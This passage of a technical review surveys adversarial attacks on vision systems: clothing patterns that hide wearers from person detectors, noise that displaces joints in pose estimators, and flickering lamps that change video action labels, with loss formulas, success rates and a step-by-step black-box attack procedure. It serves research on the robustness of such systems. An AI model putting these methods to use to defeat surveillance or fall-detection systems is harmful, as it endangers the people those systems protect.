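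Another hypothesis is that the pattern strengthens a competing class. One patch by Thys and colleagues looked like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. *DOEPatch* reports that its patches sharply reduced the number of candidate boxes for "person" and somewhat increased those for other classes. But resembling another object is not enough. In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019), pasting a small picture of a face into an image had no effect on face detectors, while optimised patches suppressed correct detections.

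Competition between classes also cannot explain every result. Wu and colleagues found that a patch designed to hide people also hid most other objects. Average precision for televisions was 12.4 with this patch and 61.8 with a grey one. This suggests that some patterns weaken the network's response to objects in general.

### From one detector to another

If a pattern exploits weaknesses specific to one detector, it should often fail on others. Xu and colleagues found that a shirt designed for either of their two detectors fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of frames, even in digital tests. The AdvCaT pattern for Faster R-CNN succeeded in 92% of digital tests against Mask R-CNN, a closely related design, but in only 23% against YOLOv3. But detectors share some weaknesses. When Wu and colleagues pasted their YOLOv2 pattern onto people, the average precision of one version of Faster R-CNN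 fell from 82.2 to 21.5, compared with 50.0 for a grey patch.

Designers can optimise a pattern against several detectors at once, though this usually makes it less effective against each. Xu and colleagues did this by giving more weight to whichever detector was currently hardest to fool. In digital tests, their combined pattern had a success rate of 53% against YOLOv2 and 47% against Faster R-CNN, compared with 74% and 61% for patterns designed for each alone.

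The main targets of these clothing attacks were YOLOv2 (2016), YOLOv3 (2018), Faster R-CNN (2015) and Mask R-CNN (2017). The newest target was Deformable DETR (2021), which AdvCaT fooled in 89% of digital tests. The fall-detection pipeline by Lamsal and colleagues uses a version of YOLOv8, released in 2023. The older success rates therefore cannot be used to predict how well the same garments would work against a current detector, though an attacker could use the same methods to design new ones.

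## Does adversarial clothing work on people who walk and change posture?

Up to 2023, designers of adversarial clothing simulated wrinkled cloth and different camera angles, but they usually kept the simulated body in one posture. When real wearers walk, their arms swing across the chest, their trousers fold at the knee, and the camera records a different part of the pattern in each frame. Since 2025, several groups have included such movement when optimising their patterns. Some average the detector's score over many postures. Others render a whole walk and give certain frames extra weight to keep the wearer hidden throughout.

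### Averaging over postures

For *UV-Attack*, Li, Liang and Xiao (2025) needed a model of a moving person whose clothes they could redesign thousands of times. They started from a neural radiance field, a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density. Software produces an image by adding up the colours along a line from the camera through each pixel, weighted by density. Newer radiance fields also take the body's posture as an input, so they can show a person in postures that nobody filmed. But the colours of the clothes are spread throughout the network's parameters, which makes the clothes slow to change. In three such systems, producing one image with altered clothes took between 15 minutes and five hours.

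Li and colleagues therefore used a network that outputs, for each pixel, a position on a flat map of the body's surface instead of a colour. The software looks up the colour at that position on the map. Replacing the map changes the clothes in less than half a second, and posture only determines where each part of the map appears in the image.

To obtain postures, the researchers estimated them from a video of the wearer and added others from a public image collection. They fitted a probability distribution to these postures and drew new ones from it. The attack then looks for the value of z that will

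minimise E_{θ, η, τ, b} [ S(x(z, θ, η, τ, b)) ],

where θ is the posture, η the camera position, τ the light and b the background. The rendered image is x, and S is the detector's confidence in the box that best matches the person. The variable z is the random noise from which an image generator, Stable Diffusion, produces the pattern, so the optimisation adjusts this noise rather than individual pixels. In effect, this is expectation over transformation with posture added to the conditions that vary. Each round of the optimisation uses 100 random combinations.

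Li and colleagues tested their pattern digitally against a detector that they call both Fast R-CNN and Faster R-CNN. When the simulated body kept still, their pattern succeeded in 98.4% of cases and a pattern made by the AdvCaT method in 97.2%. Over 1,000 sampled postures, the rates fell to 85.8% and 25.5%. When the researchers used the same image generator but optimised the pattern for fixed postures, it reached only 25.4%, so the generator does not explain the difference.

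For the physical test, they filmed five people and made long-sleeved tops and trousers. When people moved freely, the clothes succeeded in 85% of cases, compared with 25% for AdvCaT clothing. In further tests, the success rate was 80–84% in a hallway, on a lawn and in a library, and 92–98% in six other indoor and outdoor recordings at 1 to 5 metres.

In simulation, covering more of the body also raised the success rate, from 23.3% with a pattern on the upper body alone to 84.4% with the arms and thighs added. When the researchers optimised the pattern on one person's body model and tested it on another's, success fell by 20% to 35%. They attribute the drop to differences in body shape and habits of movement.

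The paper also reports a 49.5% success rate against YOLOv8 in a black-box transfer test, about twice AdvCaT's 25.3%. The optimisation used the R-CNN detector and no information about YOLOv8. The test was digital, with posture sampling switched off, so it does not show how well the clothes would hide a moving person from YOLOv8.

### Hiding a whole walk

A low average score can conceal a few frames with high ones, and one of those may be enough to raise an alarm. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, addressed this by rendering complete walking sequences and minimising

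L_seq = Σ_t w_t·S_t, with w_t = e^{γS_t} / Σ_k e^{γS_k}.

S_t is the detector's confidence in frame t. The weight w_t is larger when that confidence is high, so the optimisation gives most weight to the frames where the pattern is failing. With the researchers' setting of γ = 2, a frame with a confidence of 0.9 counts about five times as much as one with 0.1.

The simulated walker wore a patterned shirt, trousers and hat. A neural network trained to imitate cloth physics calculated how the shirt and trousers moved, with the fabric's weight and stiffness varied at random. The target detector was YOLOv3.

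The researchers then made the clothes and recorded 48 clips of about three seconds each. The camera was 2.5 to 3 metres above the ground, and the wearer started 3 metres away from it. On average, the detector missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames, but it missed the wearer in every frame of only 19 of the 48 clips (39.6%). The detections must have been concentrated in particular clips, because hardly any clip would have been free of them if they had been scattered at random over the frames. A real walk past a camera often lasts longer than three seconds, which gives the detector more chances to detect the wearer.

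Zhou and colleagues also made clothes with one part of the method left out and tested them in the same way:

| Version of the clothing | Frames in which the detector missed the wearer | Clips in which it missed the wearer throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Without the sequence-level optimisation | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Without the patterned hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Without the cloth simulation | 56.6% | 2.1% |

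Realistic cloth had the largest effect. Leaving out the sequence-level optimisation had a moderate effect on the share of hidden frames but almost eliminated the fully hidden clips. The large effect of the hat suggests that the head is an important cue for the detector, particularly when the camera is above the wearer.

The full outfit also worked against two detectors not used to optimise it. YOLOv8 missed the wearer in 84.1% of frames and Deformable DETR in 62.8%.

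### Penalising a detection that ends a run

Zhou and colleagues' loss ignores the order of the frames. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed a loss that accounts for it. They targeted cameras mounted high above roads and pavements, where software often links detections from successive frames into a track. A long run of missed frames is more likely to break the track than the same number of scattered misses.

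For each frame t, let s_t be a number close to 1 if the detector misses the wearer and close to 0 if it finds them. The loss for a sequence of T frames is

L_serial = 1 − (Σ_t w_t·s_t) / (Σ_t w_t), with

w_t = α^{T−t}·(1 + λ Σ_{i=1}^{t−1} s_i·s_{i+1}·…·s_{t−1}).

Each product in the second formula is close to 1 only if the detector missed the wearer in every frame from i to t−1. After a run of k missed frames, about k of these products are close to 1, so the weight of the next frame grows with k. A detection therefore adds more to the loss when it ends a long run of misses than when it immediately follows another detection. The constant λ sets the strength of this effect, and α sets the influence of earlier frames. The researchers used sequences of eight frames and combined this loss with an ordinary loss that lowers the detector's confidence.

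In digital tests on YOLOv5n, a small version of YOLOv5, adding the new loss to a basic version of the attack raised the success rate from 82.8% to 85.4%. Adding varied postures and smoother joins between copies of the pattern raised it to 89.9%. These gains are modest, but the loss is meant to produce long runs of successful frames, which a per-frame success rate measures poorly.

The physical posture test used ten videos, five recorded indoors with the camera 3 metres high and five outdoors with the camera 5 metres high. Each video contained six kinds of movement. The table shows how often YOLOv5n detected the person, so lower numbers mean a more effective attack.

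| Clothing | Standing | Turning | Swinging arms | Walking | Running | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvTexture | 8.4% | 21.7% | 61.3% | 53.3% | 48.9% | 16.8% |
| AdvReal | 14.4% | 23.4% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 41.8% | 12.5% |
| AdvSerial | 8.7% | 17.6% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 7.5% |

AdvTexture, the repeating texture from 2022, worked as well as AdvSerial on a standing person. The gap between the methods was much wider when the wearer moved, as it was in UV-Attack's digital tests. Even AdvSerial was least effective on people walking or swinging their arms, when the detector found them 29% to 36% of the time.

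Huang and colleagues attribute this to self-occlusion, in which a moving arm covers part of the pattern and breaks up the rest, and to the moving limbs, which give the detector cues that the pattern does not suppress. This is plausible but does not account for running, which also involves large arm movements. The detector found runners in AdvSerial clothing less than half as often as walkers. With only ten videos, some of the differences between movements may be due to chance.

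The comparison with the other methods may also be uneven. The researchers optimised the AdvSerial pattern for YOLOv5n, but for the rival methods they used patterns that the original designers had released. YOLOv2 was the only detector that all of those releases covered, so at least some of the rivals were probably at a disadvantage.

### What crossed arms do

The clearest evidence about occlusion comes from clothing designed for thermal cameras. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* describes a coat with squares of insulating material fixed inside it. The squares block body heat, so they appear dark in a thermal image, but the coat looks ordinary to the eye. An optimisation process moves and rotates the squares on a simulated coat to lower YOLOv9's detection confidence.

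In the main test, eight volunteers turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres from the camera. The detector missed them in 80.1% of images indoors and 76.9% outdoors. When the same number of squares was placed at random, it missed the volunteers in 26.5% and 23.0% of images, so most of the effect came from the arrangement. The researchers note that the pattern fades in hot weather, when the squares are nearly as warm as the body.

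They then recorded six videos of about ten seconds for each of eight combinations of posture and arm position:

| Arm position | Success rate, standing | Success rate, sitting |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging | 81.1% | 77.5% |
| Lifted | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Spread | 73.2% | 72.0% |
| Crossed | 60.8% | 56.2% |

Lifting or spreading the arms lowered the attack's success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points, and crossing them lowered it by 20 to 21 points, a relative drop of about a quarter. The paper reports the point differences as percentages.

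The researchers attribute the difference to the layout of the coat. They assigned 24 of the 36 squares to the front and back, and the optimisation could only move each square within its own area. Raised or spread arms leave the front and back visible, but crossed arms cover much of the front. The simulated wearer also stood with hanging arms, which would explain why the clothes worked best in that position and slightly less well on people sitting down. If so, simulating more postures should reduce the smaller losses in effectiveness. It would help less with crossed arms, which hide part of the pattern from the camera, although a designer could put more of the pattern on the sleeves.

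### How far away the pattern works

Distance blurs a pattern much as a poor lens does. In the thermal study, the attack's success rate for people facing the camera stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 metres, then dropped quickly.

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of distance in simulation. They built camouflage from a set of small tiles and optimised both the shapes within each tile and the choice of tile for each position on the clothes. Each tile is either used at a position or not, so an optimiser cannot improve the choice in small steps. The software instead adjusts a probability for every tile at each position, and uses the most likely tile after adding random noise.

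The success rate of AdvTiles, an optimised pattern, fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres. Over the same range, the rate for randomly generated camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, because a distant person is harder to detect in any clothes. AdvTiles therefore saw its advantage over random camouflage shrink from 79 percentage points to 29, a larger drop than in its success rate.

Wang and colleagues also made real clothes and reported success rates above 90% at most angles around the wearer, while AdvCaT's rate varied widely with the angle. This suggests that their pattern works from different sides, but it provides little evidence about posture, because the simulated body kept a fixed shape during optimisation and they report the physical results by viewing angle rather than by movement.

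In the AdvSerial tests, greater distance helped the attacker. Huang and colleagues recorded someone walking between 5 and 30 metres from an outdoor camera. In good light, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR detected the wearer fairly reliably at close range but less reliably at medium and long range, while they detected the same person in plain clothes consistently over each detector's normal range. Distance removes detail from both the pattern and the body, so the outcome probably depends on which becomes unrecognisable first. It also depends on the lens and the image resolution, which determine how many pixels the wearer occupies at a given distance.

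Some physical tests have covered only very short distances. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* tests a printed square patch, 24 cm wide, optimised to lower the detector's confidence, shift its boxes and disrupt the step that removes duplicate boxes. The tests placed the wearer 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and from the front. The tested distances are closer to those of a door entry camera than a street camera.

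### Comparing the studies

The table covers only the physical tests. A dash means the paper's main text does not give that detail.

| Study | Target model and knowledge of it | Participants | Postures | Distance | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (UV-Attack) | Fast or Faster R-CNN, white-box | 5 people | Free movement | 1–5 m in some tests | Share of frames in which the attack succeeded | 85%, against 25% for AdvCaT |
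| Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv3, white-box | –; 48 clips | Walking | 3 m at the start | Missed frames; clips missed throughout | 86.2%; 39.6% |
| Huang and colleagues (AdvSerial) | YOLOv5n, white-box | –; 10 videos | Six kinds of movement | – | Detection rate (lower is better for the attacker) | 29–36% walking or swinging arms, 8–18% otherwise |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* | YOLOv9 on thermal images, white-box | 8 volunteers in the main test | Turning on the spot; separate test of arm positions | 3, 5 and 7 m in the main test | Missed people in sampled images | 77–80%; 56–61% with crossed arms |
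| Wang and colleagues (AdvTiles) | – | – | – | – | Success rate by viewing angle | Above 90% at most angles |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | – | Volunteers, number – | Facing the camera or turned 30 degrees | 0.5–1.5 m | Success rate over 20 trials per setting | Best at 1–1.5 m and from the front |

The results in the last column are not comparable enough to rank the methods. The target models differ in age and design, and most of the attackers had full access to them. The outfits range from a small patch to a shirt, trousers and hat. In some tests the wearer only turned on the spot, which is easier for the attacker than walking.

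The studies also define success differently. Zhou and colleagues counted a person as detected if the detector's confidence reached 0.3, whereas the thermal study required 0.7, so a wearer detected with a confidence of 0.6 would count as hidden only in the thermal study. The studies also differ in how closely the detector's box had to match the person. The thermal detector missed 7% to 8% of people even when they wore ordinary clothes, while YOLOv5n found everyone in plain clothes in the AdvSerial videos.

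AdvCaT shows how much these choices matter. Its success rate was 85.9% in its designers' physical test, 25% in a physical test by Li and colleagues, and 40.8% in digital walking sequences by Zhou and colleagues. Comparisons within a single study are safer because the camera, detector and thresholds stay the same. However, the designers of a new method ran all of these comparisons, and they had more reason to tune their own pattern than their rivals'.

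## Can a pose estimator be made to misplace or lose a body?

Adversarial clothing is meant to stop a person detector from drawing a box around the wearer. An attacker could also target the pose estimator, so that the system finds the person but passes a wrong skeleton to the action model. Researchers have caused such errors many times, from displaced joints to crowds of nonexistent people, but they did so by editing stored images, not with anything a person could wear in front of a camera.

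### Coordinates or heatmaps

Early neural pose estimators such as DeepPose (2014) use direct regression. The network condenses the image into a list of features and computes every joint's coordinates from that list. A heatmap model instead takes each joint's position from the peak of a grid of scores. Its training target is a grid with a smooth bump at the true position and values near zero elsewhere, so the model also learns where the joint is not. Unlike a heatmap model, a regression model can place a joint outside the image.

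Top-down systems and single-stage estimators can both use either kind of output. A top-down system gives an attacker two models to fool, while a single-stage estimator finds people and joints in one pass. Some single-stage designs, such as *KAPAO*, avoid heatmaps partly to run faster.

### Measuring a misplaced joint

An image classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a pose can be slightly wrong, so researchers need a graded measure. The usual one is Object Keypoint Similarity (OKS), which comes from the COCO image collection. Ronchi and Perona (2017), in *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation*, define it as

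OKS = Σ_i v_i·exp(−d_i² / (2s²k_i²)) / Σ_i v_i.

Here d_i is the distance in pixels between keypoint i in the two poses, and v_i is 1 if the reference pose includes that keypoint and 0 otherwise. The scale s is the square root of the area that the person covers in the image, according to a copy of COCO's scoring code on Hugging Face. The constant k_i allows for how precisely people can locate each keypoint, and COCO's developers derived it from 5,000 images that several people had marked. For a wrist, k is 0.124, which the copy of the code in the software library cvtools computes by doubling 0.062.

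Suppose a person covers 40,000 pixels, so s = 200. If the estimator places a wrist 10 pixels from its true position, that wrist scores exp(−10² / (2 × 200² × 0.124²)) = 0.92. At 30 pixels it scores 0.48. By Ronchi and Perona's thresholds, the 10-pixel shift is within the margin of human error (above 0.85) and the 30-pixel shift is a large error (below 0.5). On a smaller figure covering 10,000 pixels, the 10-pixel shift would score only 0.72. The score also depends on the type of joint. A 30-pixel error on the larger figure scores 0.78 for a hip, which people find hard to locate exactly, but 0.01 for an eye.

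OKS averages over all keypoints, so losing one wrist completely lowers the score of a 17-point pose by only 0.06. It can also give the same low score to a keypoint that lands near no body part, on the opposite side of the same body, or on somebody else. Ronchi and Perona distinguish these errors, which may affect an action model differently.

### The 2019 study

In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), Shah, Jain and colleagues made the first broad comparison of pose estimators under attack. They had full access to the models and capped the change to each pixel, usually at 8 brightness levels out of 255. They counted a joint as correct if it lay within half a head's length of its true position, and reported how much of its original accuracy each model kept.

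Pose estimators at first seemed fairly robust, mostly because attacking them takes more computation than attacking an image classifier. An attack that adjusted the image in a single step reduced their accuracy by about 30%, whereas earlier researchers had reported a loss of about 80% for models that label every pixel. Part of this gap comes from the more lenient measure of accuracy used for poses. Earlier work had found that about 10 steps were enough to defeat an image classifier completely, while pose estimators often needed up to 100. After 100 steps, every pose estimator tested had lost more than 95% of its accuracy. A targeted attack with the same number of steps put about 90% of the joints where the researchers wanted them.

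Heatmap models resisted attacks better than regression models. With the same type of underlying network, the heatmap model kept 17.3% of its accuracy after a 10-step attack and the regression model kept 6.8%, even though the researchers had pretrained only the regression model, of the two, on a large image collection. The most robust design, which also represents bones and larger body parts, kept 21.6%.

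Shah and colleagues suggest that the attack works better on regression models because it increases the training error, which for those models is directly related to how far the predicted joints move. In a heatmap model, the attack can increase the error by changing a heatmap's shape without moving its peak. If this explanation is right, an attack designed to move the joints directly might reduce the heatmap models' advantage.

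Some joints were much easier to move than others. On average, the models kept 3% of their accuracy on hips and about 5% on knees and ankles, compared with 24% on heads and 35% on necks. This may be because the training images were cropped around the person, so the head appeared in a similar place in most of them, while the limbs could be almost anywhere.

An attacker can also add bodies. On photographs containing several people, Shah and colleagues attacked an estimator that finds all the joints first and then groups them into people. The average number of people it reported rose from 2 to 119 per image. They also attacked the detector of a top-down estimator, leaving the rest of it alone, and its average rose from 6.6 to 12.3. In one photograph, both estimators placed human skeletons on giraffes.

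These errors may be hard to notice from the heatmaps alone, because the bumps kept almost the same shape under attack. The researchers concluded that checking the shape would not reliably reveal an attack.

### Searching without access to the model

Later attacks needed smaller changes or less knowledge of the model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues still used full access to the models in *Local imperceptible adversarial attacks against human pose estimation networks* (2023), but they needed to change only about 4% of an image's pixels. Their targets included ViTPose, the pose estimator in Lamsal and colleagues' fall-detection pipeline.

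Mroczek and Kepski removed the need for access to the model's parameters. Their 2026 attack on sports videos, called OKS Attack, needs only the keypoints that the estimator outputs. For each frame, it works as follows:

1. The software runs the estimator on the clean frame and keeps the pose as a reference. The attacker therefore does not need to know the true joint positions.
2. It adds strong random noise to the frame, which usually changes the estimated pose a great deal.
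3. It makes 30 random variations of the noisy frame, all equally far from the clean one in pixel values. It runs the estimator on each and chooses the variation whose pose is least similar to the reference.
4. It takes a small step along the line between the clean frame and the noisy one, which adjusts the amount of noise. It then returns to step 3, for 15 rounds in total, and limits the change to each pixel to 10 brightness levels.
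5. It reuses the finished noise, slightly weakened, as the starting point for the next frame. This helps the error persist over time and shortens the search.

The score in step 3 is

S = 0.9·OKS(P_t, P) + 0.1·OKS(P_{t−1}, P),

where P is the pose from the altered frame, and P_t and P_{t−1} are the poses from the current and previous clean frames. A low score means that the altered pose fits neither of them.

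Each frame can take up to 902 runs of the estimator, so one second of video at 25 frames per second can take more than 22,000 runs. This is feasible for a stored recording but hardly for a live camera, where the attacker would also have to insert the noise before the frame reached the estimator.

Mroczek and Kepski tested four estimators on about a third of the test videos in Penn Action, a collection covering 15 sports actions. They passed the estimated poses to an action model and compared the attack with random noise that had the same pixel limit and number of queries.

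| Pose estimator | Fall in OKS under attack | Action accuracy, clean video | Action accuracy, random noise | Action accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, top-down | 0.132 | 79.0% | 78.1% | 72.9% |
| MobileNetV2, top-down | 0.149 | 73.5% | 72.4% | 66.3% |
| YOLO-Pose M, single-stage | 0.080 | 76.8% | 72.5% | 69.9% |
| YOLO-Pose S, single-stage | 0.115 | 71.7% | 65.3% | 57.9% |

The attack lowered action accuracy by 6.18 to 13.86 percentage points. Random noise lowered the top-down systems' accuracy by only about one point, so the search caused nearly all of their loss. The single-stage estimators were more sensitive to noise of any kind. For YOLO-Pose M, random noise caused more than half of the loss.

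Each pose in this test had 13 keypoints, so the average fall in OKS was equivalent to losing one or two joints completely in every frame. Small shifts in many joints, or the loss of the whole person in some frames, could produce the same average.

Larger pose errors did not always go with wrong action labels. MobileNetV2 had the largest fall in OKS, but its action accuracy fell about half as much as YOLO-Pose S's. Mroczek and Kepski report that the attack damaged poses more in videos whose action label changed. This was true for ResNet-50, where OKS fell by 0.199 in those videos and by 0.116 in the others, but for MobileNetV2 the fall was slightly smaller in those videos (0.123 against 0.134). Their poses were poorer before the attack, which may have mattered more than the size of the additional error.

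The noise was probably visible. The attacked frames scored 0.68 to 0.71 on a measure of image similarity where identical pictures score 1. In a survey by Shah and colleagues, people had about a 48% chance of noticing noise limited to 8 brightness levels, slightly lower than the limit in this attack.

### Lost people and misplaced joints

For ResNet-50, the test with boxes from the clean frames showed that more than half of the damage came through the detector. Mroczek and Kepski ran the same test on MobileNetV2 and also tried hand-marked boxes.

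| Source of the boxes | Fall in OKS, ResNet-50 | Fall in OKS, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on the attacked frame | 0.132 | 0.149 |
| Detector on the clean frame | 0.054 | 0.085 |
| Hand-marked box | 0.041 | 0.071 |

For MobileNetV2, clean boxes reduced the fall by 43%, somewhat less than for ResNet-50. The rest of the fall came from misplaced joints. The detector contributed its share partly by missing many people entirely. With MobileNetV2, lost detections rose from 8.6 to 21.6 per video.

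These shares may depend on the search method, which selects noise by its effect on the whole system. The resulting noise may therefore act mainly on the detector whenever that is the easier model to fool. A search aimed only at the joints could displace them further.

The test also gives a rough check on the 2019 finding about heatmaps. Both top-down estimators use heatmaps, while YOLO-Pose predicts coordinates directly. With clean boxes, the heatmap models lost 0.054 and 0.085, compared with 0.080 and 0.115 for the two versions of YOLO-Pose. This fits the earlier result, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. When the detector was also under attack, the heatmap systems lost more than YOLO-Pose, which suggests that a robust way of locating joints is of limited use if the detector supplying the boxes is easy to fool.

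### Attacks on digital humans

Some estimators reconstruct the whole surface of the body, including the hands and face, from a single image. They can animate digital humans in live streams, virtual reality and games. They output rotations for 53 joints, 10 numbers for body shape and 10 for facial expression. A standard body model, SMPL-X, turns these into a three-dimensional surface.

*Unveiling Hidden Vulnerabilities in Digital Human Generation via Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on pose estimators called Tangible Attack. Despite its name, it only edits image files. Two image-generating networks produce noise suited to the picture, and the software refines that noise using the parameters of one estimator, SMPLer-X-H. The attack raised that estimator's average error in locating points on the body's surface by 41%, from 41.2 to 58.1 mm. The same images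 raised the error of five other estimators by between 4% and 38%.

A simple one-step attack did more damage to SMPLer-X-H than the more elaborate Tangible Attack, raising the model's error to 64.3 mm. The main advantage of Tangible Attack is that it transfers better to other models. On the smallest model in the same family, it raised the error by 38%, compared with 4% for the one-step attack.

In the paper's own results, the strongest random noise raised the error of SMPLer-X-H by 14%, to 47.2 mm. That is about a third of the increase that Tangible Attack caused. These results do not fully support the paper's description of the effect of random noise as negligible, at 1% or less.

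The noise from Tangible Attack is easy to see, so Li, Geng and colleagues looked for a less visible attack (*LatentStealth*, 2025). Their software compresses the image into a short numerical code, changes the code slightly and converts it back into an image. The difference from the original becomes the starting noise, which the software refines in three rounds. The error of SMPLer-X-H rose from 41.2 to 88.6 mm, while the image remained almost identical to the original (similarity 0.98).

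Much of this error was in the position of the body as a whole. When the researchers corrected for overall rotation and scale, the error still rose from 24.6 to 43.9 mm, but by less than half as much as without the correction. The digital human would therefore face the wrong way or be the wrong size, as well as having the wrong pose.

LatentStealth may also be less practical than the paper suggests. The paper describes an attacker who sees only the model's outputs, but each refinement uses the gradient of the model's error, which normally requires access to the model's parameters. Li and colleagues did not test the attack against ordinary image processing such as JPEG compression or smoothing, and they acknowledge that this processing could weaken or remove the attack's effect.

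### What a printed attack would have to overcome

All of these attacks on pose estimators are digital. Shah and colleagues listed "t-shirt attacks" as future work in 2019, and Mroczek and Kepski still listed physical attacks as future work in 2026. A brief search found no test of a printed or worn pattern aimed at keypoints, though one may exist.

Most digital attacks can change the whole frame, including the background, but a wearer controls only their own clothes. The noise also has to line up closely with the image. When Shah and colleagues mirrored noise made for a particular image, the pose estimators kept 70–75% of their accuracy, compared with 5–10% with the original noise. A person who walks or turns would disturb the alignment much more than mirroring does.

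A universal pattern, which the attacker computes once and adds to any image, avoids part of this problem. Shah and colleagues made patterns that changed each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels, and the estimators kept only 9.9% of their accuracy on new images. The patterns worked equally well when mirrored. Those made for heatmap models looked like faint arms and legs scattered across the picture. The estimators often output a similar wrong pose for different people. When a pattern made for one model was used on another, accuracy fell by 30–40% on average.

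This suggests that a pattern might imitate body parts without being matched to a particular photograph. But the universal patterns covered the whole image and were never printed or photographed. A pattern on clothing would also move with the body whose joints it was supposed to displace. Expectation over transformation might help with this, as it does for patterns against detectors, but the designer would have to cause a similar error in enough successive frames to affect the action label.

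When Li, Jin and colleagues placed a plain white patch in the middle of each image, the error of SMPLer-X-H did not change noticeably, so covering part of the scene is not enough in itself to make a pose estimator misplace or lose a body. There is much stronger evidence for physical attacks that use clothing to hide the wearer from the person detector, such as the camouflage by Wang and colleagues. An attacker who can tamper with training data might instead plant a backdoor in the pose estimator.

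## Can patterns or light change the action that a video model reports?

An attacker may be able to change the action that a pixel-based model reports without hiding the person or displacing any joints. Researchers have often done this by editing stored video, and in a few tests they have done it in front of a camera with a coloured lamp, a patch or a printed texture.

Video is harder to attack than a photograph because software cuts the stream into short clips, and the attacker does not know when each clip starts. The person and anything they carry also move across the image. The model combines neighbouring frames too, so the effect of a pattern in one frame depends on the frames around it.

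### Clips that start at an unknown moment

Li, Neupane and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, studied the timing problem on C3D, a network that takes 16 frames at a time. They assumed the attacker could intercept the video on its way to the model and add faint noise in a repeating sequence of 16 frames. A clip that starts at the sixth frame of the sequence contains the end of one copy and the beginning of the next.

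Noise designed for one alignment with a clip often failed at another. Its success rate fell as the offset grew, then recovered as the offset approached 16 frames and the noise and clip lined up again. The researchers also calculated noise for the same frame in clips with different starting points. When the frame came fifth in one clip and ninth in the other, the two noise patterns had an average correlation of 0.39 (identical patterns would have a correlation of 1).

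Their solution was to train a noise generator on every alignment at once. If p is the noise sequence, x a clip and f the model, the generator minimises

Σ_o L(f(x + Roll(p, o))),

where Roll(p, o) moves the sequence along by o frames and returns the overflow to the start. The loss L has two parts. One lowers the score of the correct label for a chosen action, such as falling, and the other keeps the correct labels for all other actions, so that a burst of strange labels does not reveal the attack. C3D mislabelled the chosen action more than 80% of the time, both for everyday actions and for hand gestures, and still labelled most other actions correctly.

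The researchers also tried adding the same noise image to every frame, so timing doesn't matter. This worked well for some videos but not others. They suggested that an attacker could put such a pattern on transparent foil over the lens, but that would require access to the camera.

### One frame out of 32

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Just One Moment*, used 4,000 videos from Kinetics to test how much three video models depend on individual frames. Each model takes 32 frames at a time. With full access to the models, they altered only the most vulnerable of the 32 frames, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. This fooled the models on 97% to 100% of the videos. Changes of at most two levels still fooled them on 60% to 83%.

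In two of the models, I3D and SlowFast, every fourth frame was far more vulnerable than the rest. I3D's first layer combines five neighbouring frames but weights the fifth about ten times as heavily as the first. The layer then moves on by two frames, and the next layer skips every other result, so only every fourth frame receives the large weight. SlowFast processes all 32 frames in one branch and every fourth frame in another, and its vulnerable frames were exactly the eight that enter both branches.

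The third model, ir-CSN, processes the frames more evenly and had no such pattern, but every frame was vulnerable. At the limit of 16 levels, attacks on even its least vulnerable frame succeeded 75.4% of the time. Skipping frames therefore explains which frames are weak in the first two models, but it does not fully explain why one frame can outweigh 31 others.

Hwang and colleagues also used the four-frame cycle to attack a video stream whose timing was unknown. They altered four frames in every 32, spaced so that one always fell on a vulnerable position. With stronger noise prepared in advance, the attack fooled I3D and SlowFast on more than 70% of new videos. All of these tests were digital. The noise varies from pixel to pixel and lasts for about a thirtieth of a second, so neither clothing nor an ordinary lamp could reproduce it.

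### A flickering lamp

A change in lighting is easier to produce in a real room. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, shifted the colour of each whole frame by a uniform amount. For I3D, which took 90 frames at a time in their tests, the attack consists of only 270 numbers: one each for red, green and blue in every frame. Noise that varied by pixel would need about 13.5 million. The attacker looks for the sequence of colour shifts δ that will

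minimise (1/N) Σ_n ℓ(F(X_n + δ), y_n) + λ[β₁D₁(δ) + β₂D₂(δ)].

F is the model, X_n is one of N training videos, and y_n is its correct label. The loss ℓ is high when the model favours the correct action. D₁ measures the size of the colour shifts, and D₂ measures how abruptly they change between frames. The coefficients λ, β₁ and β₂ weight these penalties.

For a single known video, an average shift of about 1% of the brightness range was enough to fool I3D every time. A single sequence used on all videos needed an average shift of 15.5% and succeeded on 93% of them. To make the attack insensitive to timing, the researchers applied expectation over transformation to time, moving the sequence by a random number of frames at each training step. This lowered the success rate to 83%.

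Part of the effect comes from flicker of any kind. With shifts of up to 20% of the range, random flicker fooled I3D on as many as 48% of videos on average. In tests with three related networks, flicker optimised for one model fooled another on 56% to 75% of videos, only 12 to 17 percentage points more than the most effective random flicker.

For the physical test, someone performed actions in a room lit by a computer-controlled LED bulb. In one recording, I3D correctly labelled the action "ironing", then changed to "drawing" shortly after the flicker began, once the 90-frame clip had filled with flickering frames. Pony and colleagues published example recordings but no success rate for the bulb. Nguyen and colleagues' survey gives 93% as the bulb's success rate, but that figure comes from the digital test on I3D with the flicker synchronised to the video.

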